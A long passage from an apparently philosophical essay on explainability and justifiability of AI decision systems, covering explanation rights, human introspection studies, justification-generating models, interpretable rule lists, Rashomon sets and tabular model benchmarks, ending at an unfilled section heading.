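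Suppose a company often has to choose between two finalists to lead a new research team. A published checklist of degrees, publications and years of experience picks the better finalist 70 times in 100. An experienced manager who can consider anything she notices picks the better one 80 times. The company must explain each choice to the loser. If the manager follows the checklist, her explanation is true and anyone can check it, but the company makes 10 more poor appointments in every 100. If she follows her judgment and cites the checklist, the appointments are better but some of the explanations are false. She could instead say honestly that the winner seemed to have a better feel for which problems matter. That may be true, but the loser can't check it.

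The same trade-off arises in AI systems. A simple scoring rule is like the checklist, and a network that responds to patterns nobody listed is like the manager. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that requiring "thick" explanations would systematically make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right by itself. This fits Vredenburgh's own test for rights, which is whether anyone could reasonably reject the burden. Other applicants bear some of that burden if a company keeps choosing the wrong people.

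How much accuracy a company would lose is an empirical question, and the 10 appointments above are invented. The argument also applies to some decisions better than others. An official who decides whether someone qualifies for a benefit has criteria set out in a statute. A loan falls between the two cases, because the bank knows it wants repayment but has to discover which facts predict it. Vredenburgh could add that she asks mainly for the rules and the reasons for them, which is less than a full account of each choice. Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions sometimes owe thick explanations, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Those grounds could cover many of the welfare and criminal cases that make people want a right to an explanation.

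In a related argument, Robbins (2019) claims that an explanation of a model's output is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. If they know that, he argues, they can write the rules into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. But knowing which considerations are acceptable isn't always enough to write the rules. A banker may know that missed payments are an acceptable consideration and ethnicity isn't, but not know how much weight to give a missed payment from three years ago. Machine learning can supply the weight, and an explanation could still reveal that the model used a forbidden consideration.

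### The charge of a double standard

Several sceptical arguments appeal to the fact that human decision-makers, like the manager in the example, can't fully explain themselves either. Some philosophers object that regulators hold opaque models to a standard they would never impose on people. They argue that humans are about as opaque as AI systems and that society accepts the limited transparency of humans, so it should also accept AI systems that are equally transparent.

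In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords declared it unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The critics reply that no judge or loan officer could meet this demand if it meant describing the processes inside their own head. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that one can explain behaviour by physics, by how a thing is designed to work, or by beliefs and desires. Saying that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her evening without mentioning neurons. Officials give reasons of this kind, so the critics want explanations of models at a similar level. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10 percent of her driving at night.

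These critics support a legal right to explanations and object only to making it too demanding. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Parole decisions would need regular independent reviews of performance, while certification beforehand might be enough for a system that ranks web pages.

Their insurance example gives the driver something to act on, but it isn't equivalent to Mary's reason. Mary explains what she saw in favour of staying in, while the insurer tells the driver what would have changed the result without explaining why night driving should count. A human underwriter might not volunteer a reason for that, but the driver could ask.

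### How well people know their own reasons

The first step of the double-standard argument depends partly on psychology. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had affected their choice.

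In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. Researchers have since found the same effect, called *choice blindness*, with jam and tea in a supermarket and with moral and political opinions.

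Neither experiment establishes how often people are wrong about their reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that the shoppers may have looked along the row from left to right and tended to prefer the pair they had examined most recently. Position would then have affected the order of their comparisons, but they would not have weighed it as a reason, so their denials would have been nearly correct. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues reported in 2013 that participants detected about 80 percent of swapped photographs if an interviewer had first helped them recall how they made their choice, compared with about a third otherwise. People may therefore have better access to their reasons than their first answers suggest.

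The experiments also involved trivial choices between very similar things. A loan officer has a file and criteria to apply, and he may know quite well that an applicant's debts decided the matter. The worrying case is an officer who rejects an applicant because he dislikes her accent, but sincerely cites her debts. The experiments show that he could make this mistake without feeling any doubt. Professional experience may not protect him. A 2018 review concluded that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

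People also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. The Psychologist reports on a research team who think that we "delude ourselves" in this way, and that it may be harmful to demand more transparency from inscrutable but more accurate algorithms than from the humans they replace. The magazine's writer points out that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being "more accurate", which somebody has to establish for each use. The philosophers who complain of a double standard, however, think a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified once it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulation should then push it to perform as well as it can.

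### What a human decider adds

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for some situations. One common argument for it is that a single model can repeat the same mistake across a great many cases. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 5 percent of the people who would repay. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good borrower is

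0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use the same model and the same threshold, the chance is 5 in 100. The average accuracy is identical, but in the second case the same people lose everywhere. Real loan officers share prejudices, so their errors are not independent and the true contrast is smaller.

Opponents of a double standard answer that some human decisions reach just as far, such as a supreme court's rulings, which bind a whole country. They argue that wide reach raises the stakes and therefore the standard, for courts and models alike. That seems right in principle, but in practice it would still mean holding a shared model to a higher standard than any one loan officer. Repetition also makes a model easier to audit, because an auditor can submit the same application a thousand times with small changes, which would be impractical with a loan officer.

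The philosopher Uwe Peters offers a different reply. In an abstract reproduced in Ethical Psychology's *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2024), he argues that people who explain their decisions often then regulate their behavior to fit the explanation. A manager who says she rejected someone for lack of experience has a motive to apply the same test to the next candidate, so her statement can help predict her later decisions even if it poorly describes why she made the first one. AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves in this way, and Peters warns that their explanations may mislead people who expect such self-regulation.

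This reply answers the charge of a double standard, but it also helps the sceptics. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four functions of reason-giving in law. Giving reasons leads to better and more just decisions, helps people to challenge decisions, respects the humanity of both parties, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Much of this depends on restraining a human decision-maker. An official who must write down her reasons thinks more slowly and worries about what colleagues and appeal judges will say. A model has no such worries, and an explanation that a separate program produces afterwards doesn't affect the model's output.

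Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find that explanations of AI outputs for ordinary users serve only the fourth function well, which they regard as a danger. An explanation can make people accept a decision whether or not the decision is good. In an experiment with 4,250 participants, giving reasons made both human and automated public decisions seem fairer. Even an empty reason can persuade people. In Ellen Langer's 1978 photocopier study, 60 percent of people let a stranger with five pages go ahead of them when she gave no reason, and 93 percent did when she said she had to make copies. When she had twenty pages, only 24 percent agreed with or without the empty reason, so empty reasons may persuade people less when they have more to lose.

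Wasserman Rozen and colleagues say less about the people who design and use the model. They think any effect of requiring explanations on designers is probably weak, but a bank that must give reasons for every refusal has a motive to choose a model whose refusals it can explain. They also acknowledge that they don't yet offer an alternative to explanations.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman instead proposes avoiding systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check the outputs. He thinks it matters that someone can explain the decision, even if an opaque system supported it. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, similarly proposes keeping the existing standard for human decisions when public agencies use AI. The agency would remain fully responsible for its decisions, and people could question them in ordinary language.

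Under either proposal, the official has to do more than find respectable reasons for whatever the model recommends. Otherwise she is like the participants who explained why they had picked a photograph they had in fact rejected.

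## The view that the decision needs justifying, not the model's workings

Some philosophers want institutions to look for good reasons for a model's recommendation after the model has made it, as long as nobody presents those reasons as a description of the model's workings. An official who thinks the reasons produced the recommendation deceives herself. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that what matters to the people a decision affects is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation.

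### What an explanation promises

The argument depends on the difference between motivating reasons, on which someone acted, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not anyone acted on them. Babic and colleagues apply the distinction to models roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a decision should give its motivating reasons.
2. Post hoc methods such as LIME promise these reasons but only fit a simpler model around a single case afterwards. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so the line that fits Steve's refused loan won't fit Stacey's.
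3. When a model works on images, genetic data or health records, people have no other way to get at its motivating reasons.
4. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can find by moral argument without opening the model.
5. So people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

Babic and colleagues still favour simple, readable models for critical decisions when developers can build them. Like reliabilists, they think people can trust a model without understanding it, but they also require a moral argument for what it does to people.

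To show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, they imagine a transparent program for allocating organs. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, but it also reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understands this program will trust it less. The example proves their point, but it also shows why understanding is useful. Patients can object to the rule about cars because they can see it. If the program were opaque, a hospital could defend most of its allocations with good medical reasons and never discover the rule.

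### The appeals court

Babic and colleagues compare justifying a model's output with reviewing a trial in the American federal courts. An appeals judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and the trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. She checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound. Even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too friendly to the police, she still reviews only the opinion. Similarly, when a judge decides whether "navigable waters" include wetlands, her wish to protect wetlands doesn't make her reading of the statute any better or worse.

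They admit that there are exceptions. An appeals court will want to know if the trial judge took a bribe, so motives matter when they are bad enough. A model that has learned to penalise an ethnic group seems closer to the bribed judge than to the former prosecutor, and nobody will discover what it has learned without examining it.

The analogy is also weak on timing. A trial judge gives her reasons when she decides the case. American courts hold government agencies to a similar rule, and an agency is more like a welfare office or a public hospital than a trial court is. Brandes (2026) reports in *Record Sufficiency* that the Supreme Court restated this rule in 2020. Under it, a court considers only the reasons an agency relied on when it made its decision. The agency may later elaborate on those reasons, but it may not add new ones. An official who writes down her own reasons as she accepts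 a model's recommendation could meet this standard, but one who looks for reasons only after somebody complains could not.

Babic and colleagues see no problem in producing justifications after a decision, since a normative reason is equally good whenever someone states it. They acknowledge that an appeal is a second look at a justification that already exists. But their argument overlooks the decision subject's interest in when the reason is given. If the institution had to commit to a reason before anyone complained, it would have more difficulty choosing whichever reason suits her case.

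### Tom's place in the queue

Tom needs a kidney, and an automated system has put him low in the queue. To judge whether he belongs there, Babic and colleagues would consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how well he would cope with surgery, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. They might also set limits that hold whatever the consequences, such as never counting his race. A list of the inputs that most affected his score wouldn't show whether he belongs low in the queue.

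Babic and colleagues then make the case more extreme. Of the 100 patients in the queue, 50 are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and they have the first 50 places. The other 50 are black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. Tom, who is black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place.

Babic and colleagues discuss a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, and find that they refuse black patients four times as often as white patients. They say that the rule still justifies these decisions if the white patients really are sicker, but may not if doctors more often fail to recognise illness in black patients. In Tom's queue the white patients are in worse health, so a rule of helping the sickest first could produce this order. Whether that is the right rule for kidneys is a moral question. But the hospital can investigate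 the factual question of whether its measure of sickness overlooks black patients by using an independent measure, without examining the model's workings.

In another variant, a random draw decides everyone's place. Babic and colleagues say that one could then defend the outcome despite its racial pattern, because the procedure was neutral. Unlike the medical defences, this one depends on how the queue actually came about. If an administrator sorted the patients by race and then claimed to have drawn lots, his justification would be false, however fair lotteries are. The queue itself is strong evidence against him. The chance that a fair draw would put all 50 white patients first is

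1 / C(100, 50) ≈ 1 / 10²⁹

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose which 50 patients come first. An institution that defends a decision by its procedure has to be able to show that it followed that procedure, so it can't rely on normative reasons alone.

Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should appeal to the process, the outcome or both, but they suspect that it depends on the context. Drawing lots might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but they think it would normally be wrong for kidneys. A balanced outcome isn't always enough to justify a decision. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest patients, notices that most of them are white, and switches to treating the poorest. Even if the totals end up balanced, the hospital still owes people a reason for changing the rule.

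This flexibility is sensible, but it risks letting a hospital defend each decision by its process or its outcome, whichever looks better. Babic and colleagues hope that justifications will act as a check on power, because whoever states a reason can be challenged on it. For that to work, somebody has to decide in advance which kind of reason counts.

### A second model that argues for the first

Other defenders of this view go further and claim that all the reasons people give for wanting transparency are really reasons for wanting justifiability, so a justifiable model doesn't need to be transparent. Their claim is about decisions in which a model makes a recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. In one of their examples, a parole hearing, it isn't enough to tell a prisoner that the psychiatrist who assessed him is extremely reliable. He will want to know how it could be true that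 he is still dangerous.

Justifiable AI is a hypothetical system in which an opaque model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, argues that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation. Baum and colleagues would instead have the second model report the first model's reasons, so that people can compare them with the normative reasons. Justifiable AI tries to give the normative reasons directly.

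Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating this step. They argue that the facts in a model's training data can't determine which ethical principle should take priority. A model may discover what most people believe is right, but most people can be wrong, as many were about slavery.

The main example in favour of Justifiable AI, Chemo, concerns Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but the nausea and mouth ulcers would ruin his enjoyment of food. Food is central to his culture, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it, though he hasn't worked out what this means for his treatment. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group.

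An accurate explanation of the output would mention Dave's ethnicity, which might lead him to reject the option that suits him best. The second model's argument would instead draw Susan's attention to the importance of food in his life. Susan has rechecked her reasoning and found no mistake. She can't tell whether she or the system is wrong this time just from knowing that the system is usually right, but the argument would show her what she missed.

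This is a good account of what Susan needs, but unlike Susan, readers of the example know from the start that palliative care is right for Dave. Suppose her next patient belongs to the same ethnic group and cares little about food. The system may recommend palliative care for him too, and the second model may write the same argument. Susan can discover the mistake by asking him, and she has more reason to ask if she knows that his ethnicity affected the recommendation. An explanation would therefore help her check the justification.

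### A better argument from a worse model

Reliabilists can object that such arguments are unnecessary. Suppose model A is right 99 percent of the time and comes with no arguments, while model B is right 80 percent of the time and is paired with a second model that generates arguments for its answers. If A and B disagree, it seems a doctor should follow A. Defenders of Justifiable AI reply that this depends on B's argument. A is wrong in 1 case in 100, and the argument may show that this is one of them. A's record no longer matters if the argument includes conclusive evidence.

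They are right in principle, but the doctor would have to be very good at judging arguments. Suppose the models answer yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, A will be right and B wrong about 198 times, while B will be right and A wrong about 8 times. B's answer always comes with an argument. If the doctor accepts 90 percent of the sound arguments and 10 percent of the bad ones, she will side with B correctly about 7 times and wrongly about 20 times. To do better than she would by always following A, she would have to accept less than 4 percent of the bad arguments while still accepting 90 percent of the sound ones. She might manage that if B's arguments cite facts she can check, such as an allergy in the patient's file, but it would be harder if B produces a plausible essay about the patient's best interests.

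The defenders accept that people can be fooled, but answer that people are better at finding mistakes in others' arguments than at producing sound arguments themselves, which is why scholars have peer review. They also say that an argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert may notice. But the mistake may be an omission, and readers often can't tell from an argument what its author left out.

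### A reasonable letter for every refusal

A more serious worry is that the justifications will hide bias, as in a case called Bank Loan. Sam, who is black and has a credit score of 680, applies for a loan, and the bank's system recommends refusing him. The second model's justification is that his score is below 720 and his income is within a certain bracket. But the first model typically rejects similar white applicants only if their scores are as low as 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, since lenders can reasonably differ about how much risk to take. The banker considers one application at a time and may not remember the justifications for the others, so she agrees with every recommendation.

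Defenders of Justifiable AI accept that this is unfair, but deny that transparency would solve it. They argue that an explanation of Sam's refusal wouldn't reveal the double standard, because somebody has to compare many decisions to see it. They also argue that finding race in the model's formula wouldn't prove that the bank was unfair. Past injustice has affected people's wealth in ways that the bank's other data don't fully capture, so even an accurate and unbiased estimate of repayment may depend partly on race or a proxy for it. The defenders recommend regular audits to check that the bank's justifications are consistent with one another.

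They are right that a transparent model would still need audits. But checking the justifications for consistency may not be enough. In Bank Loan, the auditors can find the conflict because the second model's justifications include the thresholds. Suppose they instead gave whatever was weakest in each file, such as Sam's short time in his job or the next applicant's high rent. Every justification could then be true and consistent with the others, even though the bank was holding black applicants to a stricter standard.

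To detect this, auditors could compare approval rates for black and white applicants with similar finances. They could also resubmit Sam's application with only his race, or details that indicate it, changed. The second test shows what the model's output depends on without anyone having to read the model's weights, and this limited transparency improves the audit. Sam can't carry out either test himself, but if he learned that his race had affected the output, he would at least have a reason to demand one.

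The defenders also reply that the fairness of the banker's procedure matters more than the fairness of the model. In their example, a banker requires a score of 700 from everyone, so she refuses an Indian applicant called Shyam, whose score is 680. She doesn't know that the model requires 710 from Indian applicants. No Indian applicant happens to have a score between 700 and 710, so the model's extra requirement makes no difference. If one with a score of 705 did apply, the banker would see that the model's recommendation didn't fit her standard and would approve the loan.

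This works if the banker decides by her own standard and overrules the model when necessary. The defenders assume the same when they discuss planning. They argue that Sam gains little from learning that the model penalises him for his race, which he can't change, and is better off if the banker applies reasonable standards that he can try to meet. But if she usually does what the model recommends, he might meet the standard in his letter and still be refused for a reason the letter didn't mention.

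### Publishing what a system is for

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, start by justifying the whole system. In one of their examples, a stadium's owners are considering face recognition to keep out terrorists. *Design publicity* would require the people responsible to publish four things:

- the system's goals and constraints, such as preventing attacks without discriminating or turning away too many innocent fans
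- how the developers turned these into something measurable, for example by treating a terrorist let in and an innocent fan kept out as equally bad errors
- how well the system performed, how the developers tested it and on what data
- proof that the stadium applies the same rule to everyone

What a system is trained to maximise matters more than it may seem to. If one visitor in 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that admits everybody is 99.998 percent accurate but stops no terrorists. Security experts who know that the vendor trained its system to maximise accuracy can object to that choice without understanding the network.

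The fourth item would provide the evidence needed to defend Tom's place by appeal to a lottery. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital in a dystopian country that uses fair software to distribute a scarce life-saving resource at random. When the head physician's son needs the resource, the person in charge recognises him and gives it to him without a draw, so the hospital isn't using the software consistently. Loi and colleagues note that technical methods can prove that a system followed the same rule each time without revealing the rule.

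They draw on Rawls to argue that if a system's design is justified and the institution applies it consistently, all the resulting decisions are just, including those based on mistaken predictions. This resembles the moral argument that Buijsman finds in reliabilism, but here the public can also examine and dispute the system's goals.

Consistency alone wouldn't protect Sam, since a bank can apply a discriminatory rule to everyone. Publishing error rates for each racial group might reveal the discrimination, but Sam still wouldn't learn whether the bank was right about him. The defenders of Justifiable AI similarly object that a good track record doesn't show Susan whether the system is right about Dave. Loi and colleagues want to give the public what it needs to judge the system from an impartial standpoint, and they don't claim to replace individual explanations.

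### Explaining decisions instead of deciders

Robbins also thinks that the demand for reasons should apply to decisions. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but if she suddenly starts dancing, she can shrug and say she doesn't know why. It would be odd to conclude that children in general must be "explicable". Babic and colleagues offer their account as a way to carry out this idea, but Robbins concludes that if a decision needs an explanation, people shouldn't leave it to machine learning.

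He also thinks the actual basis of a decision matters. Suppose an algorithm labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race, and the man happens to be one. The label is correct, but his race doesn't justify it. Robbins compares this with a chess player who finds an excellent move because it makes the board look balanced. Nobody should ask that player for advice about the next move. Babic and colleagues can answer that they also require reliability, and that a few more games would show the player's method to be unreliable. But test results don't always reveal a bad basis. The model that relied on the scanner mark did very well on every test at hospital A.

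His "Catch-22" is the claim that anyone who can check a model's explanation doesn't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reject it because people may know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to weigh them. But that doesn't show that anyone needs an opaque model. For example, if a law school considers only college grades and admission test scores, a simple formula may combine the two well enough.

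### Justifying a credit score

Some proposals ask for both explanations and justifications. Brandes reports that Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer think explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decision systems legitimate, and that they treat justifiability and contestability as the key requirements. A bank would not meet this standard if it sent Sam a good argument for refusing him but gave him no way to contest it.

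Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, use "justification" to mean the norms and values that guide a system's use. They distinguish this from a generated rationalisation of one output. They drafted two example justifications for a system that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. One gives points for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people, and the other lists the ethical principles behind the system. They suggest adding a sheet on whether the system met those principles in practice, without which the list would do little more than state good intentions.

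In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) makes a legal case for justification in credit scoring. He distinguishes the *context of discovery*, how someone reaches a conclusion, from the *context of justification*, how they defend it. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't justify her ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard. In his view, the bank should set out the facts of the applicant's case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and give an argument connecting them to the refusal. It isn't enough to tell her that her age contributed 40 percent to the refusal.

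Despite his paper's title, Górski wants this justification in addition to a technical explanation. He suggests that a language model could write it from the applicant's file and the output of explanation methods, supported by a layer of logical rules because language models sometimes invent facts. A faithful technical explanation would help tie the letter to what the scoring model did. With only the file, the language model could probably write one convincing letter refusing Sam at 680 and another approving a white applicant with the same score.

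## The view that opaque models should be avoided or kept to limited roles

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If a bank can print the rule by which it refused an applicant, for example, it doesn't need a second program to write a justification. On a less strict view, institutions may keep opaque models but should limit what the models do.

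### An explanation that always matched the model

Rudin argues that when a simple model is used to explain an opaque one, either the explanation is sometimes false or the opaque model is unnecessary. Suppose a bank explains loan refusals using a simple model fitted to imitate its neural network. If the two models agree on 90 percent of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 percent. If they always agree, the bank can discard the network and use the simple model.

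A model that reproduces every output of an opaque model may still use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

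The argument works against explanations that try to copy a whole model. But a statement about one case, such as "you would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt," can be true without replacing the model. Rudin replies that several such statements may be true of the same applicant, and that the bank doesn't know whether the applicant would find it easier to save money or to find a better-paid job. This makes the statement incomplete but not false, though an applicant who could read the whole rule could compare the options herself.

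Rudin also has practical objections to complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If staff enter 1 percent of answers wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a person's file is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

With three inputs it would be about 3 percent. COMPAS also does not account for how serious the current crime is. A judge is supposed to consider that separately, but may not know that the score leaves it out.

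For loans, Rudin suggests a model made of a list of conditions, any one of which is enough for refusal. The bank might refuse anyone with a short credit history and one bad past account, anyone with four bad accounts, and anyone with a recent missed payment and a high share of missed payments overall. Even if the model had hundreds of conditions, the bank would need to tell a refused applicant only the one she met, and that condition would be the actual reason she was refused.

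### Four lines against a commercial score

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built a model of this readable kind for reoffending. Their program, CORELS, searches for the list of rules that minimizes

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

They set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule has to correct at least half a percent of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217. This is a typical result:

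1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores. Over ten splits of the data, the rule lists were correct for an average of 66.5 percent of people in the test sets. COMPAS was correct for 66.0 percent, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Neither figure is impressive, since a model that always predicted that people would not be charged again would have been correct for 54 percent of the people in the data.

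COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether simple models can match complex ones. Angelino and colleagues ran a better test, comparing their lists with several standard methods, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

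### The Rashomon set

Rudin has a general explanation for such results. In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman named the *Rashomon effect* after it, meaning that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as

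R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is a class of models, L(f) is a model's average loss on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin within which other models count as equally good.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. An eight-layer neural network predicted defaults with 72.2 percent accuracy, boosted decision trees with 72.3 percent, and an interpretable additive model with 73.8 percent. A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72 percent. The models relied on different information. Scrambling one summary measure of risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 percent but the additive model's by 1 percent.

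The argument that a large set of good models contains a simple one is geometric. Every possible model can be represented as a point in a space where models that behave alike are close together. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ, and the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ. The complex model at the centre then has a simple neighbour inside the ball, and therefore inside the Rashomon set. A set with room for several separate balls contains several simple models.

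Noise makes a large Rashomon set more likely. One of two borrowers with identical records may later fall ill and fail to repay. No model can predict this from the records, and a complex model is likely to fit accidents in the training data that don't recur. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), a paper from the same group, argues that developers respond by turning to simpler model classes, in which a larger share of models are good.

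The theory relies heavily on the assumption that a simple model is always close by, which is nearly what sceptics doubt. Rudin and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because small decision trees can approximate larger ones, but how well they do so varies by dataset. The size of θ also matters, since even a margin of one percentage point means 100 more mistakes for a bank with 10,000 applicants. The theory is best read as a reason to search for a simple model. Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy first step of running several standard methods to see whether they perform alike. If they do, a simple model is probably worth looking for.

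The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for the bank, because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. An applicant whom one model rejects might have been accepted under another, so accuracy doesn't explain why the bank chose the model that rejects her. Rudin and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because a bank can pick the fairest or most readable of these models without losing accuracy, but the bank then has to defend that choice.

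### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

For tabular data, meaning records arranged in rows and columns like a bank's, the answer has changed recently. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. Since then, tabular foundation models have come to dominate the leading benchmarks. These are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A bank gives the network the records of its past borrowers and a new applicant, and the network predicts the applicant's outcome without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one of these models, dates the change to the preceding year.

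The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo ratings, as in chess, according to how often one beats another across 51 datasets. At its launch in June 2025 a more conventional neural network led, with boosted trees close behind. These are some of the ratings in *TabAbax* (2026), a November report on another foundation model:

| Method | Kind of model | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque foundation model | 1,957 |
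| TabPFN-3.5 | Opaque foundation model | 1,859 |
| CatBoost | Opaque boosted trees | 1,400 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable additive model | 1,254 |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 988 |

An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs, so a bank can print the curve that shows how risk changes with age. Its rating, on the usual Elo scale, implies that it would do worse than CatBoost on about 70 percent of datasets and worse than Kumo-Tabular on about 98 percent. The claim that interpretable models perform as well as opaque ones on tabular data is therefore no longer true in general.

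But Elo ratings are based on wins, regardless of how small the differences are. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and its main opaque rivals scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. These differences were well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. The explainable boosting machine made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one foundation model took about 19 minutes.

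In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Foundation models did best on average, and their advantage was largest where there were few borrowers or very few defaults. A bank with 200,000 past borrowers may therefore lose little predictive performance by choosing a readable model instead, while a bank launching a new kind of loan may lose more.

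Finding a good readable model also takes work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into two classes, such as defaulters and repayers, so developers have to try several methods. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

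Some researchers are trying to make foundation models more readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version that predicts from a weighted combination of past cases and shows the weights. Across 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of that of a comparable opaque version. A bank could use it to show an applicant which earlier borrowers counted most in the prediction about her. But a network still determines which borrowers resemble her, and she may reasonably want to know in what way they are similar.

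Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate for images and text. The Rashomon argument helps less there because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to make many models equally good. No one can write a short rule about single pixels, either. Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in its training images. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The comparisons are more informative than a map of the image regions a network used, but the network also learns its own measure of resemblance. A doctor may see that it matched a shadow on a scan to an earlier tumour without knowing whether the match was based on shape, brightness or a trace left by the scanner.

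For some tasks, there may be no simple model that is as accurate as an opaque one. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that institutions should openly weigh the accuracy lost by using a simple model instead of hiding this tradeoff behind post hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold".

Rudin proposes two rules that regulators could adopt. The stronger would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The recent results support starting with the weaker rule, because the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies so much between tasks that it can only be measured by comparing the two directly.

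### What a readable rule leaves open

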